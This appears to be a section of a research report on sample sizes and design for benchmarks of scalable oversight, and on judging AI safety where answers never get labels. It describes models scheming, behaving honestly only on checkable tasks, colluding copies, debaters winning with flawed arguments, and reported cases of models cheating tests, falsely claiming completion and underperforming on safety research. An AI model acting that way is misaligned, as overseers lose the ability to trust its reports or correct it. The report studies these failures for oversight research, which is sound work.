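Suppose the critique turns a wrong verdict into a right one on 15% of items and does the reverse on 10%. The variance is 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475, so n is about 776, roughly half the earlier number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing helps whenever the same items tend to be hard in both arms.

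The paired formula also works for forecasts. To detect a difference of 0.01 in Brier score when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10,

n = 7.84 × 0.10² / 0.01² = 784

A standard deviation of 0.10 is a reasonable first guess. If the true probability of an event is 0.7, moving a forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 produces differences with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Researchers should replace the guess with a figure from a pilot.

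The research part will probably have to be much smaller. If each training experiment takes 65 hours of chip time, like those in Wang, Liu and colleagues' records, running 300 new pairs would take 39,000 hours. With 300 items in each arm, a test comparing accuracies near 60% could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

With model judges, researchers can also gain precision by running each judge several times on every item and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. After a certain number of runs, further gains in precision require more questions.

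### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent items, but ten forecasting questions about the same election are likely to succeed or fail together. If items come in groups of m and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, researchers should multiply the sample size by the design effect

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, D is 1.9, so the number of questions needed rises from 784 to about 1,490, or 149 groups. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. With the same grouping, a test of that size could reliably detect only Brier differences of about 0.022 or more.

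Even a very small correlation within groups can substantially increase the required sample when the groups are large. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in a large cluster randomized vaccine trial in schools* gives an example with 50 students per school and a correlation of 0.008. The required sample grows by 39%, from 4,644 to 6,465 students in each arm.

Groups of unequal size need still more items. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the design effect for this case as

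D = 1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

where m̄ is the average group size and CV is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. If the groups still average ten questions but CV is 0.8, D rises to 2.54 and the forecasting part needs about 1,990 questions.

Ignoring groups of related questions can make a result look far more certain than it is. When Miller analysed Anthropic models' scores on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Getting the standard error down to the naive figure would have taken about nine times as many questions.

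Repeating the same items doesn't solve the problem of having too few of them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* describes a 2026 evaluation that ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each, with a design effect between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, those 468 paired comparisons were equivalent to about 38 independent ones.

### How many judges to recruit

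The judges are a sample too, and a critique that helps one person may confuse another. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculate how many scans radiologists would need to read to detect a given difference between two kinds of heart imaging. Six radiologists would need 170 scans and five would need 213. With three, even 2,000 scans would not be enough to tell whether a difference came from the imaging or from those particular radiologists.

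The design effect, D, gives a rough estimate of how many people the benchmark needs. If each judge assesses 20 items and the correlation between results from the same judge is 0.05, D is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 2,870 judgments instead of 1,470, which takes around 144 people.

In practice, the data will be grouped by both topic and judge, and no simple formula covers both. Stevenson recommends simulation for complicated designs like this. Researchers generate many datasets with a known effect, run the planned analysis on each, and count how often it detects the effect.

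People may also learn from the critiques or come to depend on them. Researchers should therefore randomize the item order separately for each judge and check whether the critiques' effect changes between early and late items.

### Limiting the number of comparisons

Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. With six uncorrected pairwise tests, at least one difference appeared significant in 19% of the simulations. In real data on six models, five of 15 differences were significant before correction and three after.

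Naming one main comparison for each part, between the critique arm and the plain-answer arm, can avoid most of this problem. Dividing the 5% risk among four tests leaves 1.25% for each. That replaces 1.96 with 2.50 in the formulas and raises the required number of items by about 42%, from 1,470 to about 2,090. Other comparisons are still worth reporting as exploratory results.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software for paired tests, grouped data and corrections of this kind. The software needs a table with one row for each combination of item and model, so researchers should save results in that form rather than as averages.

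### Registering the analysis

Before collecting any judgments, researchers should publish a dated plan with the main comparisons, the sample sizes, the rules for excluding judges or items, and the analysis code. Recchia and colleagues registered both of their studies but still had to correct logical errors in the first plan, and some of its statistical models turned out to be too complicated for the data. Running the code on simulated data beforehand would catch many such problems.

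The researchers also changed the instructions and pay between two waves of their second study. Participants given a list of model-written points to check did significantly worse than the control group in the first wave, but not in the second. Nobody can tell whether the changes or chance caused the difference. If researchers have to change a procedure partway through, they should restart that part or analyse the two periods separately.

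*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes three further safeguards that would suit an oversight benchmark:

- A null test compares two conditions that researchers know to be the same. They could randomly split the plain-answer judges into two halves and run the main analysis on them. If this often produces a significant difference, the standard errors are too small.
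- A positive control has an effect that researchers know to be large. For example, a critique could quote the planted error and explain it. If judges don't improve even then, they may not be reading the critiques.
- Equivalence bounds state in advance which effects are too small to matter, such as anything between −3 and +3 points. Researchers can then claim that a method makes no useful difference only if the whole confidence interval lies within the bounds.

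### Sealing and replacing items

Nobody can see the labels for forecasting questions early, because they don't exist until the events happen. For the other parts of the benchmark, someone outside the research team can hold the labels and release them after all the judgments are in. If the team publishes a cryptographic hash of the label file at the start, it can later prove that nobody changed the labels.

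Items in live benchmarks quickly lose their value as tests. In June 2026, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava) tested AI systems on ten mathematical problems that had come up in the contributors' own research. It then released the problems with human solutions, AI solutions and referees' reports. This lets outsiders check the grading, but any model trained later may have read the answers.

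The benchmark should follow the same cycle of testing, publishing and replacing. An item expires when the test includes a model released after the item's label became public. A passage with a planted error also expires when the test includes a model newer than the original paper, because a model that has memorized the original text can find the change without understanding it.

Commercial models also receive the questions through their developers' servers. Unless a developer agrees not to keep them, it is safer to use each question in only one round.

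New items may be harder or easier than the ones they replace. Researchers can measure this by running at least one older model on every batch. If the older model's score falls from 74% to 68%, the new batch is probably harder, so a similar fall in the judges' scores doesn't mean the critiques have got worse.

Each new question format also needs a pilot. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, one bot maker lost about $500 in prize money because of a single bug that affected a rare format.

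### Measuring the gap again for each model

The performance gap between the strong model and people can almost disappear within a year, as it did in Metaculus' tournaments between spring 2025 and spring 2026. A benchmark that still used the 2025 measurement would have listed the model as weaker than people after their performance had become hard to tell apart.

AI has also improved quickly at mathematics. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system scored six out of ten on the June problems. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. By October, when OpenAI released its large collection of results, the June score was no longer a good guide to what models could do.

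Each new strong model therefore requires new measurements of the model alone, the lay judges and the best available specialists. Specialists are expensive, and showing that a model with 85% accuracy beats specialists with 80% takes about 900 items per group. If the budget covers only 200, the results can still support a claim that an oversight method helps lay judges, but probably not that it works above the human level.

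The software around a model also affects the measurement. Metaculus estimates that good software for searching and combining forecasts gives a leading model a gain equal to about nine months of progress in the model itself. Researchers should give the strong model a competent set-up in every round and describe it, or an improvement in the software could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

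### Reporting each source separately

The invented results below are for lay judges. The forecasts have Brier scores, where lower is better, and the other parts have accuracies. The last column shows the improvement from the plain-answer arm to the critique arm, with a 95% confidence interval. For simplicity, only the forecast intervals account for groups of similar items.

| Part | Items per arm | Unaided | Plain answer | Critique | Model alone | Gain from critique |
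|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,490 | 0.220 | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.001 (−0.006 to 0.008) |
| Research results | 300 | 55% | 66% | 67% | 70% | 1 point (−7 to 9) |
| Planted errors | 1,500 | 52% | 71% | 83% | 78% | 12 points (9 to 15) |
| Proofs | 1,500 | 54% | 74% | 79% | 82% | 5 points (2 to 8) |

A single average would depend mostly on the mix of items. Averaging the three gains in accuracy gives 6 points, but pooling all the items gives 7.8, because the research part is small. Adding more planted errors, which are easy to make, would raise the pooled average without any change in the method.

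Researchers should divide a benchmark by what determines the labels, not by where the questions came from. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's "market questions", such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can be settled from a database just like its "dataset questions". When categories overlap like this, a higher score in one is hard to interpret.

The forecasts and the research results both show almost no gain from the critique, but the forecasts are stronger evidence that it doesn't help. Nearly all of the forecasting judges' improvement came from seeing the model's plain answer. If the researchers had registered 0.01 as the smallest Brier improvement that matters, this would be good evidence that adding the critique has no useful effect. The research result is compatible with anything from a loss of seven points to a gain of nine, so it is weak evidence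 about whether the critique helps or hurts.

The gain from critique is statistically significant on proofs but not on research. However, the difference between the two gains is four points, with an interval from −4 to 12, which is too uncertain to conclude that critique works on proofs but not on research. The difference between planted errors and research is clearer, at 11 points with an interval from 3 to 19.

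There are several possible reasons why the critique helps most with planted errors:

- The edits may leave traces that the critic recognises. Researchers can repeat the test with errors that authors made by accident and later admitted. If the gain falls to about five points, the planted errors were probably exaggerating it.
- The critic may be able to point to one visible mistake, which a judge can check easily. If so, the gain should shrink when the error is an omission.
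- Labels in the other parts may contain more errors. A second person can check a random sample of labels from every part without seeing the judges' answers.

The column for the strong model alone shows that judges with a critique did better than the model on planted errors, so they contributed something of their own. They did worse than the model on proofs, where trusting it would have been right more often.

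That alone doesn't justify dropping the critique for proofs. Suppose that when the model argued for the wrong proof, judges were right 35% of the time without a critique and 52% with one. Someone who always trusted the model would have been wrong every time. Compared with trusting the model, using the critique would therefore reduce accuracy by three points when the model is honest, but offer some protection when it isn't. The value of that protection depends on how likely the model is to mislead its overseers, which this benchmark doesn't measure.

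## What labelled tasks can show about tasks that never receive a label

A task can enter a benchmark only if someone eventually learns the answer. Overseers will most need help with questions where that may never happen, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release. If a developer releases the system and a year passes without trouble, it may be safe, or it may not yet have had a chance to do harm. If the developer holds it back, nobody finds out what it would have done. The question gets a clear label only if someone releases an unsafe system and it causes harm.

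Tasks that never receive a label are a severe case of selective labels. A hospital can learn about its untested patients by testing some of them at random, but researchers have no definitive test of an AI system's safety to run on a random sample, so they have to extrapolate from tasks that do have labels.

### Why safety judgments are hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a scenario in which AI agents gradually take over the research meant to keep their successors safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents are honest.

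One reason is that the research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Researchers can't directly measure how a model would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm. They measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal. If people judge this badly, agents trained on human approval will learn to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model can tell from the name that it is being tested.

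Another reason is that pieces of evidence can fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study always clears an innocent model and misses a scheming one 30% of the time. If the studies' mistakes are independent,

P(scheming | ten clear results) = 0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.8)

which is about 1 in 680,000. Now suppose all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case every study misses a scheming model. Even if each study still has an overall miss rate of 30%, the chance that all ten miss is now about 0.1 instead of 0.3¹⁰. The probability of scheming is then 0.02/0.82, or about 1 in 41.

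A benchmark that scores the studies one at a time can't distinguish these two situations, because each study is as reliable in one as in the other. The paper therefore suggests testing agents on predictions about correlated events. For example, a judge could estimate the probability that one party wins all of five close states, which depends on how strongly the polls' errors are correlated across those states.

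The third problem is that there is no safe way to learn from failure, because people may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after they have released a dangerous model. By contrast, physicists could give up the aether when experiments contradicted it, and their mistake had done little damage.

Human research has these problems too, and the paper's claim that automated research will be worse rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. The paper cites some errors in current models' work. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such tasks in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, so they are weak evidence of how many go unnoticed.

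### Two substitutes with known answers

The same paper proposes two kinds of test task. The first kind is easy for an expert to judge but hard for anyone else, as in sandwiching. The second comes from research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Tasks with expert answers can closely resemble the real problem. But like any sandwiching test, they can't reveal a mistake that all the experts make, which is the paper's main concern.

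Completed research can reveal some of those mistakes, but only on questions that an experiment could settle. Test builders could learn more from it by also recording what experts believed before the results came in. On the questions the experts got wrong, they could then check whether the oversight method led judges to the truth or to the experts' mistake. There may be few such questions. If experts were wrong on 10% of 300 questions, the judges' accuracy on those 30 would have a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

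### The case for extrapolating

The best case for extrapolation combines several kinds of evidence. One is a benefit that appears with several sources of labels, which the benchmark in the previous section was designed to look for. If the benefit also persists as the capability gap between the strong model and the judge grows, there is some reason to expect it to persist when the gap grows further. A theory of why the method works can help identify the conditions it needs, and researchers may be able to check those conditions on a task even when they can't check the answer.

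A theory of when an oversight method fails matters most, because a trend can end without warning. Suppose a dishonest argument in a debate contains one false step, and the opposing debater has time to check 20 steps. The opponent always finds the flaw in arguments of up to 20 steps, so debate would have a perfect record on a benchmark of short arguments. In a 200-step argument, the opponent would find the flaw only 10% of the time. Testing more capable models on short arguments would never reveal this, but a theory that identified the number of steps as the limit would predict it. Developers could then use debate only where arguments are short enough, or change the rules so that a single hidden mistake can't decide the outcome.

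Small experiments have already revealed a problem of this kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving describes experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A debater could win by giving a long, plausible but false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could say something was wrong but not what. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that the problem could affect any method of scalable oversight.

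Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that plans to study superhuman AI through mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce obstacles that may appear later. The physics debates show that such experiments can reveal failures. Showing that a method will succeed is harder, because it means ruling out obstacles nobody has thought of.

Extrapolating in small steps is more reasonable than making one large jump. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The risk of error also accumulates over small steps. If each generation helps to assess the next, and each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only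 about 60%.

### The case against

A strong model may behave differently on tasks where nobody can check its work. If it can tell which tasks have labels, it could be honest on all of those and dishonest on the rest, and no labelled test would reveal the difference.

Secret checks help if the model can't tell which tasks they cover. Suppose it cheats on 10% of tasks, and overseers check 50 tasks at random using a method that always detects cheating. The chance that they find nothing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a model can probably recognise that a request to prove a theorem is easier to check than a request to assess its successor. Test builders can measure this risk by asking another capable model to sort tasks by whether people could check them. The more accurately it sorts them, the less reassuring good behaviour on the checkable tasks is.

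Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Whatever the reason, researchers can notice underperformance only if they know what good performance would look like. On tasks where they don't know this, they might accept the poor work.

Even an honest model may not behave as well on a different kind of task. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hopeful scenario in which developers first train agents under close oversight on tightly constrained tasks, such as writing a specified program, and then direct them to prevent an AI takeover, with broad freedom in how they do it. The second step depends on the agents' good behaviour carrying over from tasks that people can check to one that they mostly can't.

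Irving distrusts this sort of generalisation, partly because of experience with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built around 2022. Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but would write racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this too much. In a more recent example, the weak-to-strong method did well on chat data but produced no clear gain in Anthropic's production training.

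Irving also expects a sudden change once models pass human ability, because all existing data come from below that point. In Go, for example, a model trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and loses badly to a stronger player. The RLHF study described earlier found a similar problem with human evaluators.

Distrusting extrapolation doesn't have to mean thinking the problem is hopeless. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Scores on labelled tasks can't settle this dispute, because it is partly about whether institutions would act well on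 the evidence they had. Christiano shares some of the concern about institutions. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong.

### Logical consistency

Some checks need no labels at all, so overseers can use them on the tasks that benchmarks leave out. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for answers that can't all be right. Their rules state that if some inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy a relation P, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q. A model f passes if

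P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong by five percentage points or more, though the check doesn't reveal which.

Chess is a good test because programs play far better than people, but any beginner knows some of the rules that the programs' evaluations should follow. For example, without pawns or castling, rotating the board does not change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions and had Leela Chess Zero evaluate each version on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In the second group, at least one evaluation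 of each position must have been wrong by more than 0.25.

Larger searches made Leela more consistent, but an eightfold increase reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Deliberately looking for failures found many more than sampling positions at random did, up to nine times as many in the strongest version tested. A low failure rate on random questions can therefore be misleading if someone is likely to look for failures.

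In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added a crime to the suspect's record. An overseer could check safety assessments in a similar way, by asking a model how likely a system is to be safe, adding a failed honesty test to the evidence and asking again. A higher answer would be suspicious, but it wouldn't always be a mistake, since a perfect record without the failed test might have suggested that the system was hiding something. Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that have no such exceptions. These rules find fewer problems but guarantee that each one is real.

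A model that is consistently wrong passes these checks. If Argentina's true chances are 10% and 85%, forecasts of 50% and 70% are both badly wrong but don't contradict each other. A model that calls every AI system safe may never contradict itself either.

Later work has used consistency to produce answers as well as to test them. The unsupervised elicitation method described earlier searches for labels with few contradictions, so finding few contradictions in those labels is weak evidence that they are true. Testers need to check the labels against consistency rules that the method didn't already use.

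### Peer prediction

Peer prediction compares what several people or models say and what each expects the others to say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* illustrates this method with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point? The answer is four, because going round the larger circle adds an extra turn, but most people say three. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, and the people who set it got it wrong.

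Suppose Alice answers four and predicts that Bob will say three. Bob answers three and predicts that Alice will also say three. Only Alice's prediction is correct, so the method rates her as the better expert. This works because someone who knows more can often imagine how the question looks to someone who knows less. An observer who can't solve the puzzle could use the method to find the right answer even though the official answer key was wrong.

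The simple version can also identify the wrong person as the better expert. Someone who believes the Earth is flat can correctly predict that Bob will say it is round, while Bob will probably fail to predict the flat-Earther's answer. The theory excludes this case by assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs, updates them perfectly and answers honestly. Real people and models don't meet these conditions.

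A second version drops the assumption that Alice and Bob are honest. A third participant, Carol, reads Alice's answer and estimates how likely Bob is to give each possible answer. Carol earns a reward for accurate predictions, and Alice scores well if Carol assigned a high probability to Bob's answer. Lying should usually lower Alice's score, because false information makes Bob's answer harder for Carol to predict.

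However, Alice gains nothing by revealing a fact that only Alice knows, since it can't help Carol predict Bob. A model's plan to deceive its overseers could be such a fact. If Bob and Carol were copies of the model, they might know about the plan, but then all three could collude. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* recommends a large and varied group to make both problems less likely, but acknowledges that this is not a robust solution. It also leaves open how peer prediction compares with debate and simple consistency checks.

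Peer prediction also misses errors that the whole group shares. If every model had learned from the same faulty solutions that the answer was three, each model's answer would help predict the others', so the method would not detect the error.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the right answers.

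Each question has K possible answers and K specialists, one for each answer. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, chosen at random from the K − 1 wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is A, it picks the ruled-out answer with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer, then

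A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

These labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so researchers need more of them. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, they need

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

With four options and 70% accuracy, 386 of these labels are as informative as 100 ordinary ones. With ten options, it takes about 1,240.

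The specialist has to be chosen at random. If specialists decided for themselves what to rule out, they might pick only absurd answers that the model would never give. Then q would be 1 and the formula would give perfect accuracy, however bad the model was.

Specialists' mistakes also have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose specialists reject the correct answer in 5% of their "no" verdicts. The model in the example would then avoid the ruled-out answer only 87% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. Its estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%. If the specialists made the same mistakes as the model, the estimate could instead be too high.

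This method can detect a model that is consistently wrong if specialists can recognise some of its wrong answers. It can't help with a question such as "Is this system scheming?", because there are only two answers and ruling one out would require knowing the other. It could be more useful for asking which of five causes best explains a model's strange behaviour, if the correct cause is among the five and a specialist in each could say whether it was responsible.

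### Testing the checks themselves

Researchers can use labelled tasks to measure what share of errors a label-free check finds. Suppose a consistency check flags 40% of a model's wrong answers on labelled tasks and none of its right ones. If the check then flags 8% of the model's answers on unlabelled tasks, the natural estimate is that 0.08/0.4, or 20%, of those answers are wrong.

That estimate assumes the check catches the same share of errors on both kinds of task. If it catches only 10% of errors on the unlabelled tasks, perhaps because the model's mistakes there are more consistent, the true error rate is 80%. Researchers could measure the catch rate on several kinds of labelled task to see how much it varies, then report a range of error rates instead of a single estimate. The true rate on the unlabelled tasks could still lie outside that range.
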